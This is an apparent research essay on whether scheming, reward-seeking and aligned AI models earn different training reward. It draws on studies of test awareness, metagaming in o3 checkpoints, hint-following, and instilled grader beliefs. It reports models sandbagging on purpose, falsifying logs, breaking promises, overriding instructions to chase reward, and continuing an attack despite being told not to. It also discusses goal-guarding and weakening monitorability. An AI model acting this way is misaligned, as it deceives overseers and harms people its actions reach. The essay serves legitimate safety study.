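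A Redwood Research analysis from March 2026 argues that these wider motives reduce reward when episodes affect one another. In confession training, for example, a model does a task and then, in a separate episode, earns reward for describing honestly how it did the task. If the model used a trick that developers would want to fix, an on-episode reward seeker reports it because the confession episode rewards honesty. A beyond-episode reward seeker may hide the trick so that later copies can keep using it, and so earn less reward for the confession. If the first task had no exploit, though, there is no trick to hide. Confession training would then mainly lower the reward of schemers that had something else to conceal, such as earlier undermining.

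Shared codebases create a similar conflict. Imagine that one copy of a model writes the meeting function while another builds the calendar that displays the results, and that each copy earns reward only for its own part. If the first copy spends a tenth of its reasoning budget helping the second, it has 90 percent left. At the earlier assumed rate of 5 percentage points per doubling, this costs it

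$$0.05 \times \log_2\frac{1}{0.9} \approx 0.008.$$

If it does this in one episode in ten, it loses about 0.0008 on average. Trying to influence the tasks or grading of later episodes would also take effort, and a monitor might sometimes penalise the attempt.

An aligned model might help the second copy too, because the developer wants the whole calendar to work. If it does, and each part is rewarded separately, the aligned model and the beyond-episode reward seeker lose similar amounts of reward, and only the on-episode reward seeker keeps its full score. Cross-episode effects may therefore distinguish on-episode reward seekers from other models more reliably than they distinguish schemers from aligned models.

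In *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, Højmark and Newman (2026) of Apollo Research found that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, without prompting, about how its actions would shape future models. For example, it considered that training might reinforce a misaligned action and make similar ones more likely later. OpenAI has reported the same kind of reasoning in an internal model during reinforcement learning. The model sometimes asked developers to leave its output out of training or to give the attempt a negative reward. If developers had agreed to the negative reward, the model would have given up reward on one episode to influence later behaviour.

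A schemer protecting its goals would need this kind of reasoning, but GLM-5.3 appeared to think it was protecting the goals its developers intended. Its behaviour is better evidence that models can look beyond the episode than that models which do so are schemers.

A model with a beyond-episode motive may have no way to act on it if each episode runs in isolation. For example, a model that writes one function in an isolated container, with no access to other copies' work, can't help those copies by doing its own task worse. It behaves like an on-episode reward seeker, so training can't distinguish the two by their reward. According to the Redwood analysis, current training setups seem to put little pressure on beyond-episode motives, so such models could survive without deliberately hiding anything. The analysis predicts that this will change as developers train several agents together.

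Once episodes interact, training can change a beyond-episode reward seeker in two ways, both of which reduce the reward it loses. It may stop caring about other episodes, which could take only a small change to the weights because both motives aim at reward. Or it may learn goal-guarding and stop helping other episodes for now. A paperclip maximiser may never lose much reward by acting on its long-term goal, because it knows that it can't make paperclips in training, but a beyond-episode reward seeker is always tempted to act on its goal, since it can often help another copy immediately.

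Comparing only these kinds of reward-seeking model, the Redwood analysis tentatively puts the odds for near-future deployments at 55 percent for on-episode reward seekers, 25 percent for beyond-episode reward seekers that goal-guard, and 20 percent for beyond-episode reward seekers that don't. It favours the on-episode kind mainly because near-future models will probably be poor at goal-guarding, their sense of what counts as "self" seems easy to change, and at least some training episodes will probably interact. Testing is a reason to expect goal-guarding models instead, because they have a motive to hide their aims from developers, while an on-episode reward seeker has no stake in being deployed. These odds are one researcher's judgments, and they leave out aligned models and schemers with other long-term goals.

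### Telling tests from real use

How often a schemer defects too early depends partly on how readily it suspects a test. A schemer that assumed everything was a test would never defect in training and would lose no reward, but it would also never take a real opportunity to defect. It would identify every test correctly without being able to distinguish tests from real use, so an experiment that measures this ability needs examples of both.

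Souly and colleagues compared their simulated coding sessions with data from real deployment, and none of the models they tested could reliably distinguish the two. This suggests that careful simulation can lead models to treat a test as real. But the study dates from April 2026, and newer models may be better at distinguishing them.

A more recent AISI study, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly et al., 2026), found errors in both directions. It investigated an incident in which Anthropic's model Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real person's software project during a cybersecurity evaluation. The model wrote that its target was simulated, partly because the project contained an instruction file for AI coding assistants, but a human who uses such assistants would have the same file.

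Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios. Most of the models considered whether online services such as GitHub were simulated, but all except GPT-6 Astra said more often that the services were real than that they were simulated. The same transcript often contained both kinds of statement, so they don't translate directly into a rate of false alarms. GPT-6 Astra said its tool results were fabricated in 89 percent of its runs, compared with 24 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and less than 10 percent for the others. GPT-6 Astra was right, since the whole environment was simulated. But the scenarios included no real cases, so they can't show whether it would be equally suspicious of a real system.

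The measured rate of suspicion also depends on how researchers test for it. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in its written reasoning in 2 percent of runs. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified an alignment test 45 percent of the time. The question may have prompted a new suspicion or brought out one that the model hadn't written down.

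A correct judgment may not affect what the model does, either. In simulated reruns of the incident, the researchers added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the target was a real person outside the exercise. When asked, Mythos 5 then usually said that an attack would harm a real person, but it still continued the attack in every run. Even after the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs. Järviniemi and colleagues think the model was reasoning towards whatever conclusion let it finish its task, and they don't attribute this to a long-term goal. A schemer might likewise give the right answer when questioned but still have a false alarm in the middle of a long task.

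Models can also receive false information about their environment. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during evaluations. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet. These cases provide little evidence about how well a model could judge its situation unaided, but they show why even a cautious schemer couldn't simply trust what it was told.

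Findings so far differ on whether suspicion changes behaviour. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) of OpenAI compared six models' decisions in safety evaluations with similar decisions in real use. All six did worse in the evaluations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated did not significantly change its performance, but telling it what the evaluation measured did, and correct and incorrect descriptions had opposite effects.

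The blogger peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, reported a larger effect from adding one sentence, which told the model that the environment belonged to a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. With the sentence added, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2, another Anthropic model, cheated fell from 34 to 7 percent. For its predecessor, Fable 5.1, the share fell only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work, which covered one environment, very tentative. The two results may be compatible, because the added sentence told the model what the benchmark measured as well as that it was a test.

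Newer models seem to act more often on the suspicion that they are being tested. Anthropic's report on Mythos 5.2, cited by cheema (2026) in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, connected test awareness to a concrete choice in 43 percent of that model's audit transcripts. The figures for three earlier models were between 32 and 36 percent. Anthropic based these scores on the models' internal activity as well as their text. But cheema objects that the company gives almost no estimate of how the awareness changed behaviour, or in which direction.

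Counts of how often models suspect a test may become less useful when they are based on written reasoning, because a model that writes down less of its reasoning could suspect a test without leaving a record. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several properties that let monitors catch misbehaving agents are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they expected. Monitors often rely on an agent's written reasoning as well as its actions. Weaker monitoring would also reduce the reward a schemer loses by early undermining, because graders that rely on such monitors would penalise fewer of its acts.

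Nearly all of this evidence comes from evaluations, and training may be easier to recognise. A model in training sees many thousands of tasks with similar tools and grading, and reinforcement learning can teach it to act as though every task is graded. Models that grew more suspicious of being in training would then lose less reward to premature defection, even if they became no better at identifying real use. If premature defections fell from 1 in 1,000 episodes to 1 in 100,000, the average reward lost per episode would fall from 0.001 to 0.00001, which is less than the estimated loss from the extra reasoning.

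## Reward lost by misjudging what the grader wants

To earn reward, a schemer that never defects early still has to know what the grader rewards, while an aligned model can usually just read the request. Suppose the request for the meeting function also says to keep back-to-back meetings separate, such as one that ends at ten and another that starts at ten. A popular programming exercise merges them. A schemer might recognise the exercise, guess that the developers copied their tests from it, and merge the meetings despite the instruction. If the tests follow the request, the schemer fails every test that contains back-to-back meetings, while the aligned model passes all forty tests.

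A reward seeker could make the same mistake, because it also tries to satisfy the grader. Misjudging the grader can therefore create a reward gap between aligned models and both kinds of training-gaming models, but it gives no reason to expect one between schemers and reward seekers.

### When guessing loses reward

Suppose a model can either obey a plain instruction or override it, and one choice earns a reward of 1 while the other earns 0. If the model assigns probability $p$ that the grader rewards the override, it expects $p$ from overriding and $1-p$ from obeying, so it overrides when $p > 1/2$. With accurate probabilities, this policy could never lower its average reward. But in an ungameable environment, breaking an instruction that plainly states what the developer wants can't earn full reward, because that would be an exploit, so the true probability is zero and every override loses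 reward.

The model doesn't know that its environment can't be gamed. It may have trained on earlier tasks where hints about the grader were reliable, or read about exams in which the examiner wanted something other than the literal answer. It would then trust its guesses about the grader too much, and would keep following them over its instructions until training corrected it.

Aligned models can also misjudge what the grader wants. If a developer asks for back-to-back meetings to stay separate, an aligned model might assume the request was a mistake and merge them to be helpful. Only the difference between the schemer's and the aligned model's error rates contributes to the reward gap.

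### How much models reason about graders

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), by Schoen of Apollo Research and Nitishinskaya of OpenAI, studies how this kind of reasoning develops during training. In a tabletop game, a player metagames by choosing a move based on knowledge from outside the story. Similarly, a language model metagames when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario it has been given, such as which hidden tests will run on its code. Reasoning about a supervisor described in the scenario doesn't count as metagaming.

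A metagaming model can misjudge what the grader wants, and it need not even decide whether it is in training or in a test. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a model that correctly recognises a safety test but wrongly concludes that the test rewards following dangerous instructions. Such a model would lose reward if the test were a training task.

The study compared checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, from a stretch of reinforcement learning that OpenAI used to make o3 more capable. This stretch came before any safety training. The researchers also looked at the finished o3. They used a set of alignment evaluations and OpenAI's internal tests of hard engineering tasks, and an automated monitor read the models' written reasoning for metagaming. They examined five of the alignment environments more closely:

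- a survey about power-seeking, where the model can give a safety board false copies of its answers
- a question-and-answer test where the model learns that a high score will lead to unwelcome consequences, such as losing capabilities
- a log of readings that exceed a limit, which the model can falsify
- a coding task that is impossible to complete
- a repeated prisoner's dilemma

During the capabilities training, the model wrote that it was in an alignment test in a growing share of alignment-evaluation samples, up from 2 to 20.6 percent. On the engineering tasks this share stayed at zero, but metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of task. Longer reasoning doesn't explain the rise, because metagaming became steadily more common in the log environment while the number of reasoning tokens stayed about the same.

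Later training, including safety training, changed the rate very differently from one environment to another.

| Environment | Metagaming at the late checkpoint | Metagaming in the finished o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible coding task | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Test with a penalty for high scores | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Log falsification | 54.9% | 2.7% |

Misaligned actions also fell in the log environment, from 95.2 to 0.7 percent of samples. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the finished model had learned to behave well for the intended reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight. In the test with a penalty for high scores, misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent.

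These are rates of reasoning in scenarios that researchers designed to tempt the model, and they don't show how often it guessed wrong. Very simple coding problems prompted almost no metagaming, but requests to fix bugs in a codebase prompted a lot. In real use, the researchers confirmed metagaming in about 0.01 percent of sampled internal conversations with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of sampled ChatGPT replies. These two rates aren't comparable because the samples came from different models.

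Over the part of training that the study covered, the model came to think more about graders even though successful reward hacking remained very rare. Removing exploits may therefore not be enough to stop a model from guessing at what the grader wants.

### An instruction against a hint

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a related post, tests what a model does when a hint about reward contradicts its instructions. The prompt asks for an even number, but an extra block of text indicates that an odd number will earn reward. The "gaming rate" is how often the model gives an odd number. The task is so simple that it has no backstory for the model to doubt, and researchers can change one detail at a time.

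The late checkpoint from o3's capabilities training had a higher gaming rate than either the early checkpoint or the finished o3 across several wordings of the instruction. The model didn't follow hints labelled "cost" or "loss", so it wasn't just copying any number in the extra text. As training went on, it increasingly followed hints labelled "score" or "grade" as well as "reward".

The late checkpoint also put a lot of effort into working out the hint. In one variant, the researchers wrote the hint in brainfuck, a notoriously hard-to-read programming language with only eight symbols. The model decoded the program by reasoning alone and then followed the hint.

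Other variants of the prompt said that following the hint would be misaligned, then added increasingly emphatic statements that the developers did not want this. The late checkpoint still sometimes gave an odd number. When the prompt said that auditors would check a certain percentage of responses, the model's behavior depended somewhat on the percentage, but it sometimes followed the hint even when an audit was almost certain.

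Finally, the prompt included a warning that a human would read the reasoning behind any response that broke the user's instructions. This didn't reduce the late checkpoint's gaming rate to zero either. In its written reasoning, the model often persuaded itself that the threat was a bluff, for example because the dataset was too large for anyone to review. If graders really did check for compliance, this mistake would lose the model a lot of reward.

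### Reward seeking, confusion or neither

Commenters disagreed about what the experiment showed. One argued that only a model close to an on-episode reward seeker would take such obvious bait. A schemer would have good reason to ignore the hint, because following it exposes the model's misalignment and developers have techniques that would remove the behaviour. This commenter saw the environment as something like an honest test, in which a model shows its motive by taking an offer.

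The researcher presenting the environment replied that the right conclusion was ["we can't tell what it is"]. The model's reasoning was long and convoluted, and it often concluded that nobody would catch it or that the developers secretly wanted it to follow the hint, so it wasn't clearly choosing reward over concealment. It had also had only capabilities training, so it had little reason to think that looking misaligned would have bad consequences. A schemer might judge correctly that no company would do expensive retraining because of a toy number task. Or chasing reward might have worked so well for it that it did so from habit, without recalling its long-term goal. Still, the researcher doubted that this model was coherently pursuing a hidden long-term goal, because it was not yet capable of long tasks.

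The post rejects the explanation that the model was merely confused, because it kept following the hint after being told in the prompt that this was misaligned. That rules out the simplest kind of confusion, in which the model hasn't noticed that the developers object. But a model could also mistake the prohibition for part of a puzzle, and the reasoning about bluffs fits this explanation fairly well.

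The finished o3's lower gaming rate is also ambiguous. Safety training may have weakened the model's drive towards reward or taught it to recognise this sort of trap. The researcher thought recognition was part of the reason, because o3 often mentioned alignment tests in its written reasoning, but had not yet run the experiments needed to confirm this.

The size of the reward gap depends less on the model's motive than on whether the hint was true. The gaming rate counts the numbers the model chose and doesn't show what any grader rewarded. If a grader in training rewarded odd numbers, the hint would point to an exploit, so the environment would be gameable. If the grader instead checked whether the model followed the user's instruction, each odd number would lose the whole reward.

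### Doing badly to please the grader

A different experiment gives a clearer example of a model misjudging what its developers want. OpenAI and Apollo Research had trained o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model, to avoid covert rule-breaking, and then gave it further capabilities training. On the question-and-answer test with a penalty for high scores, the model deliberately underperformed in 0 of 600 samples before the further training and in 14 of 600 (about 2.3 percent) after it. If the further training had made no difference, all 14 cases would have fallen in the same group, before or after, only about once in 8,000 tries.

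When the researchers read the fourteen transcripts, they found that in many of them the model was trying to work out the purpose of the test and how to pass it. It concluded that the developers wanted a low score, so it gave them one. This looks like a schemer underperforming to protect its capabilities. In an online comment, Højmark of Apollo Research called the behavior "reward process sycophancy". According to a language model's classification of the transcripts, such reasoning had become about 12 percentage points more common on this test. The average increase across all the environments was smaller but statistically significant.

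The researchers left this analysis out of their published paper because they hadn't had time to validate it properly, and Højmark says it is probably not the full explanation. A model's written reasoning also may not reflect why it acted. Still, the result shows that the same behaviour could come from a schemer deliberately giving up reward or from a model that wanted a good grade but misjudged what the grader wanted.

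If the grader had rewarded correct answers and each of the fourteen samples had lost the full reward, the average loss on this test would have been $14/600 \approx 0.023$. Few ordinary training tasks include a statement that a high score will harm the model. If one task in 100 resembled this test, the average loss across training would be about 0.00023. Even this may overstate the gap between schemers and aligned models, because an aligned model that wanted to please its developers could also have concluded that they hoped for a low score.

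### The size of the loss

No published experiment measures how often models lose training reward by overriding plain instructions, so any estimate depends on assumed rates. Suppose that one training episode in 200 contains a misleading cue about the grader, such as a stray comment in a file or a resemblance to a familiar exercise. If a schemer acts on 40 percent of these cues, it overrides a plain instruction in 0.2 percent of all episodes. Suppose also that it notices and repairs half of its mistakes before submitting its work, and loses a full reward of 1 for each of the others. The average loss is then

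$$\Delta_{\text{misjudgment}} = 0.002 \times 0.5 \times 1 = 0.001.$$

This equals the estimated loss from defecting by mistake in one episode per 1,000.

The estimate changes in proportion to each of its inputs.

| Episodes with a misleading cue | Cues the model acts on | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | 40% | 0.001 |
| 1 in 200 | 4% | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 20,000 | 40% | 0.00001 |

The schemer's loss also depends on how the grader scores partial success. If four of the forty tests contain back-to-back meetings and the reward is the fraction of tests passed, a schemer that merges those meetings loses only 0.1. At the rates in the first row, its average loss would be 0.0001. The aligned model's mistakes also narrow the gap. If it misread instructions and lost the full reward in one episode per 5,000, the gap in the first row would be 0.0008.

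A cautious schemer could avoid most of this loss by obeying plain instructions unless it had overwhelming evidence that the grader wanted something else. In an ungameable environment it loses no reward by doing this, because obeying is always the best choice. Unlike becoming more cautious about defecting, this policy also doesn't require the schemer to give up chances at power.

### Whether more capable models make fewer mistakes

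A more capable model should be better at distinguishing a real grading rule from a stray comment. Training should also reduce wrong guesses, just as it would probably reduce premature defection. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) notes that any model can be mistaken about its target, and that continued training typically reduces such errors.

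The o3 checkpoints show why this may not reduce the total loss. The late checkpoint had more capabilities training than the early one, yet it followed the hint in the toy environment more often. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also report that the model mentioned tests much more often but did not become significantly better at telling real use from evaluations when asked afterwards. It seems to have become more inclined to speculate about its situation without judging it more accurately.

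How much reward a model loses depends on how often it overrides instructions and how often those overrides are wrong. In the example above, the model overrides instructions in 0.2 percent of episodes and loses the reward in half of those overrides. Suppose a more capable model guesses better, losing the reward in only a quarter of its overrides, but overrides in 0.6 percent of episodes because it notices more cues. Its average loss per episode is then 0.0015, up from 0.001.

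Other tests gave mixed results on whether later checkpoints favour the grader more. Højmark and colleagues did find an increase in their main experiment, which instilled beliefs about the grader through training. They also ran five tests, including a version of the number task, that stated or hinted at the grader's preferences in the model's surroundings. The early checkpoint sided with the grader more often on two of these tests, the late checkpoint did so on two others, and they tied on the fifth. The late checkpoint also did worse on IFEval, a standard test of following explicit instructions that doesn't involve graders. Some of its disobedience in the toy environment may therefore reflect poorer instruction-following in general, though this wouldn't explain why the label on the hint mattered.

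There is less evidence from newer models. Schoen and Nitishinskaya say that metagaming also increased during more recent OpenAI training runs. Anthropic noticed that Claude Opus 4.8, released in 2026, tended to reason about how its outputs would be graded, but found only modest effects on its behavior. A model can think about the grader at length and still follow the instruction, in which case any reward it loses comes only from the extra thinking.

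Training can correct a schemer's wrong guess about what the grader wants without changing the motive behind the guess. Schoen and Nitishinskaya suggest that a model may more easily adjust its expectations about what an environment rewards than start reasoning from the intended values. A schemer that lost reward for merging back-to-back meetings could learn that these graders check whether it followed the instructions as written. It would then follow instructions as reliably as the aligned model, and this part of the reward gap would disappear while the schemer kept its long-term goal.

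## Reward gained on ambiguous tasks by knowing the grader's preferences

A model gains nothing by thinking about the grader when an instruction is clear, but many requests are vague. Suppose the developer later returns to the meeting function and writes only "clean up this function". The model could rename the variables and tidy the layout without touching the logic, split the function into smaller ones, or shorten it by removing steps that do nothing. All forty tests still pass whichever it picks, but suppose the grader now includes a reward model that scores shorter code higher, so the shortened version earns 1 and the others earn 0.5. A model that knows this can deliberately choose the shortened version.

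This choice isn't an exploit, because the shortened function works and the developer could easily have wanted it. So an environment without exploits can still reward knowledge of the grader's preferences. The schemer and the reward seeker probably have the advantage here, because they have the most reason to study what the grader likes.

### What the knowledge is worth

Let $\alpha$ be the share of training tasks that are ambiguous in this way, and let $s$ be the reward a model loses by choosing a reading that the grader doesn't favour. A model that knows the grader's preferences chooses the favoured reading with probability $h_1$, and a model that goes by the request alone does so with probability $h_0$. The knowledge is then worth, on average,

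$$\alpha\,(h_1 - h_0)\,s.$$

If 10 percent of tasks are ambiguous, the hit rates are 85 and 80 percent, and a miss costs 0.5, this comes to

$$0.10 \times (0.85 - 0.80) \times 0.5 = 0.0025.$$

This amount counts against the aligned model, so it enters the reward gap as $-0.0025$. It is two and a half times the estimated loss from defecting by mistake in 1 of 1,000 episodes.

All these inputs are assumptions, and the result is proportional to each of them.

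| Ambiguous tasks | Rise in hit rate | Cost of a miss | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 points | 0.5 | 0.0025 |
| 10% | 1 point | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 10% | 5 points | 0.1 | 0.0005 |
| 30% | 5 points | 0.5 | 0.0075 |

The rise in the hit rate is probably small because a model can already infer much of what will score well from the request. Developers build graders to reward good answers, so a model that looks for a good answer will usually find one that scores well. Knowing the grader's preferences also gives an advantage only if they are consistent enough to learn. If two human raters disagree at random about whether short code is better, and no model can predict which of them will score its work, the advantage is zero. A model that guesses the grader's preferences wrong can also lose reward.

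### Who gets the advantage

An aligned model may know the grader's preferences as well as a schemer does. It has trained on the same tasks, and wanting to help the developer doesn't prevent it from noticing which answers score well. The aligned model treats those preferences as evidence of what the developer wants, while the schemer chooses the reading the grader favours because it earns more reward.

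Often both models end up making the same choice. Suppose there are only two readings, shortening the function and renaming its variables. From the wording alone, the aligned model thinks there is a 40 percent chance that the developer meant shortening. It also knows that the grader favours the intended reading 80 percent of the time. Once it learns that the grader favours shortening, its estimate rises to

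$$\frac{0.4 \times 0.8}{0.4 \times 0.8 + 0.6 \times 0.2} \approx 0.73,$$

so it shortens the function, just as the schemer does.

Now suppose the developer complained about confusing variable names earlier that day, so the aligned model initially sees only a 10 percent chance that the developer wanted a shorter function. The same evidence raises this to about 31 percent. The aligned model renames the variables and earns 0.5, while the schemer shortens the function and earns 1. The choices differ because the aligned model gives the user's likely meaning more weight than the grader does.

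They can also differ when the grader has a quirk, meaning a preference that the developer wouldn't endorse. The quirk isn't evidence of what the developer wants, so an aligned model that recognises it has no reason to follow it, but a schemer still does.

In the worked example, the aligned model's hit rate was 5 points lower. If 4 of those points came from not knowing the grader's preferences and only 1 from disagreeing with them, an aligned model with the same knowledge would trail by

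$$0.10 \times 0.01 \times 0.5 = 0.0005.$$

The schemer may gain even less from a preference that never changes. If the grader always rewards short code, training strengthens whatever makes a model write short code, regardless of its motive, so the aligned model acquires the habit without thinking about the grader. Knowing the grader's preferences matters more when they vary between environments and the model has to work out which ones apply.

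An aligned model might also ask the developer what "clean up" means. Asking is often the most helpful response in real use, but many training environments have nobody to answer. If the grader scores the question as an unfinished task, the aligned model misses reward that a model willing to guess would have earned.

### Whether a quirk is already an exploit

A reward model might score code higher when there is a comment above every line, even though the developer finds such comments a nuisance. A schemer that adds them would then earn extra reward. Whether this is an exploit depends on how strictly one interprets the developer's intent.

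On a strict reading, gaining this extra reward is an exploit, because it comes from comments the developer didn't want. The grader in an ungameable environment would then rank every version of the function as the developer would. An aligned model that knew the grader's preferences would have no reason to depart from them, provided the developer also wanted it to weigh the user's likely meaning as the grader does. It could earn less reward than a schemer only if it didn't know those preferences, so the remaining 0.0005 in the worked example would disappear.

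On a looser reading, the schemer has done what the developer intended. It cleaned up the function, the tests pass, and the developer would probably accept the result, with a little irritation. An exploit replaces the intended work with something else, whereas a grader's quirk only affects which acceptable version scores highest. So an environment could have no exploits but many quirks, each giving the schemer a small advantage.

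The strict reading keeps the reward tie nearly exact, but hardly any real grader would meet it. Skalse and colleagues proved that ignoring fine distinctions usually leaves a proxy hackable, which suggests how demanding the strict reading is. The looser reading is closer to what developers could check, since they can ask whether they would send the work back, but it has no sharp boundary. One unnecessary comment is a quirk, but if a model adds so many that nobody can read the code, most developers would call it an exploit.

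### Giving models opposite beliefs about the grader

An aligned model and a training-gaming model behave alike when the grader and the developer want the same thing. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) distinguishes them by changing what models believe about each party's preferences. It defines reward-seeking as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. This definition covers both models that want the grader's approval for its own sake and schemers, which want it as a means to something else, so the test can't tell the two apart.

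The researchers chose three Python style choices where neither option is more correct. A programmer can build a list with a one-line comprehension or a longer loop, write text in single or double quotes, and catch errors or let the program fail at once. They resemble the ambiguous cleanup request because either option gives the user working code.

The researchers used synthetic document fine-tuning to teach the model claims about the grader's preferences. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but the claims were false and often odd, so a model might have disbelieved them or suspected a test. A language model wrote thousands of documents that treated a claim as fact, including memos, news articles and academic papers, and the researchers trained the target model to predict their text. According to one document, a script for a programming video, solutions with comprehensions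 passed 96 percent of the grader's quality checks. In another, a transcript of a company meeting, OpenAI's leadership insisted on double quotes.

Højmark and colleagues used about 4,600 documents, or 10 million tokens, for each party's preference. The documents described what each party liked but never how AI models responded, because the model might otherwise have copied the behaviour without caring about the grader.

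Early experiments taught the model only one party's preference, and they failed because the model assumed that the other party shared it. One model, trained to please OpenAI's leadership, read that a fictional EU law required comprehensions. It reasoned that the leadership must support the law, so it wrote comprehensions. The researchers call this belief transfer. An aligned model makes the same kind of inference when it uses the grader's preference as evidence of what the developer wants. The result suggests that models can do this readily, although the researchers suspect that their training method may have exaggerated the effect.

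To prevent such inferences, the researchers taught each model two opposed preferences. In one copy, the grader wanted comprehensions and the other party wanted loops. In a second copy, the preferences were reversed. The other party was either the users of coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership, or the authors of the fictional EU law, which served as a control because it should matter little to a coding model. If $G$ is the grader, $D$ the other party, $f$ a style and $\neg f$ its opposite, the measure is

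$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f).$$

For example, if the first copy writes comprehensions in 90 percent of tasks and the second in 20 percent, the grader gap is 70 percentage points. A negative gap means the other party had more influence. For most comparisons, the researchers used log-odds, a scale that keeps differences visible when a rate is close to 0 or 100 percent.

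### Checking the method on models with known loyalties

To check the method, the researchers trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to please the user, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, each version sided most with the party it had been trained to please. For example, when the grader-pleasing version had to choose between the grader and users, the gap in its use of comprehensions was 81 points.

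The user-pleasing version did less well, siding very slightly with the grader against the user on three other sets of coding tasks. Højmark and colleagues attribute this more to the version's training than to the method. The original gpt-oss-120b already leaned towards the grader, and the user-pleasing version was the least committed, before the test, to the party it was trained to please. When asked directly, it named the user as its priority in 82 percent of answers, while the grader-pleasing version named the grader in 99 percent. Training it to please users still shifted its choices towards them on all four sets of tasks.

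For a more independent check, Redwood Research provided two models that it had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where they had learned to cheat by editing the tests. On the choice between comprehensions and loops, the average grader gap rose from 33 points for the original gpt-oss-120b to 86 for the version that had learned to cheat. For Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model, the gap rose from 2 to 15 points. Redwood had already noticed that Kimi K2.5 was slower to develop reward-seeking. The synthetic documents didn't mention the tricks either model had learned, so the results suggest that learning to cheat had made the models more responsive to graders in general.

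### Results from the o3 training run

The main experiment used four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. The researchers trained 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering every pair of parties, all three styles and both directions. They then tested the copies on 14 sets of coding tasks.

Averaged over these tasks, the late checkpoint sided with the grader more than the early one did, whichever party opposed the grader. The researchers put the probability that the gap between the grader and the opposing party had grown at 1.000 in all three comparisons. Gaps within pairs that didn't include the grader changed much less, so the model hadn't simply become more responsive to everyone's preferences.

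The growth was clear on short Python tasks but uncertain on a set of standard programming exercises, where the probability of any growth ranged from 0.60 to 0.81. On coding tasks that also posed an ethical dilemma, the gap between the grader and users probably shrank. How strongly a model follows the grader seems to depend a good deal on the task.

The researchers also tested honesty. The documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or the reverse. The model then had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that it needed to finish the task. The table shows how often each checkpoint broke the promise.

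| Checkpoint | Believed the grader rewarded finishing the task | Believed the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify regulatory reports, showed the same pattern. The late checkpoint was more dishonest than the early one when it thought the grader rewarded dishonesty, and more honest when it thought the grader rewarded honesty. A grader that really rewarded honesty would therefore have given the late checkpoint a higher score. In an environment that can't be gamed, a model that follows the grader's preferences more closely can behave better as well as earn more reward.

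### Objections to the study

The grader gap may have grown only because the late checkpoint was better at remembering the documents. Among the longest pieces of reasoning on ten of the task sets, the share that mentioned the documents rose from about 1 percent at the early checkpoint to 11 percent at the late one. When Højmark and colleagues counted only responses that recalled the preferences correctly, the gap still grew, with a probability of at least 0.997 in each comparison. But this filter left very few responses from the early checkpoint, at most 1.1 percent on each of those ten sets.

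A related problem is harder to dismiss: when the models reasoned about the documents, they almost always mentioned the grader's preference and hardly ever anyone else's. A model that recalls only one party's preference isn't choosing between two parties. The model may think of the grader because it cares about the grader's approval, or because it associates coding tasks with tests and scores. The researchers suggest setting the grader against Python's official style guide, which is just as closely tied to coding, but they haven't run that experiment.

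One commenter pointed out that the o3 checkpoints had no safety training and that a company's leadership would hardly care about quotation marks, so the checkpoints' siding with the grader might be weak evidence about finished models or serious conflicts. The honesty experiment partly answers the point about serious conflicts. The original gpt-oss-120b, which had safety training, also leaned towards the grader. The commenter also noted that the study examined only behaviour and didn't look for a representation of the grader inside the models.

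Another critic accepted that models adapt to what they think a grader wants but doubted that they always do so. The critic wrote that in everyday use, coding models mostly do what the user means and waste little time looking for a hidden grader, so they may chase reward mainly in settings that look like tests. The study doesn't contradict this, since Højmark and colleagues limit their conclusions to the kinds of task they tested. The objection matters less for the reward gap, because the tasks that affect reward are training tasks, which are also the most likely to look like tests.

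The evidence of growth comes from a single training run of one model family, and the researchers adjusted their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found no grader gap in a new model, they couldn't be sure whether the model was indifferent to graders or the method had failed. They also doubt that more capable models will keep believing synthetic documents. When they scanned about 80,000 responses for written doubts, they found only one in which a model seemed to suspect the planted information was fake, but models can have doubts without writing them down.

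### From following the grader to earning reward

The experiments measured which style or action a model chose, and no grader rewarded those choices. The planted preferences were false, so a model that wrote comprehensions to please the fictional grader wouldn't necessarily have earned more reward from a real one. The study shows that a model's behaviour can depend on what it believes about its grader, but not how accurate such beliefs usually are or how often they affect the reward.

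One can still ask what the measured gaps would be worth if the beliefs were true. With a grader gap of $g$, the two copies choose the grader's preferred style with an average probability of $(1+g)/2$. The original gpt-oss-120b, with a gap of 0.33, would therefore choose it about 66.5 percent of the time, and the version that learned to cheat, with a gap of 0.86, about 93 percent. If such a conflict arose in 1 percent of training tasks and the wrong choice cost 0.5, the cheating version would gain

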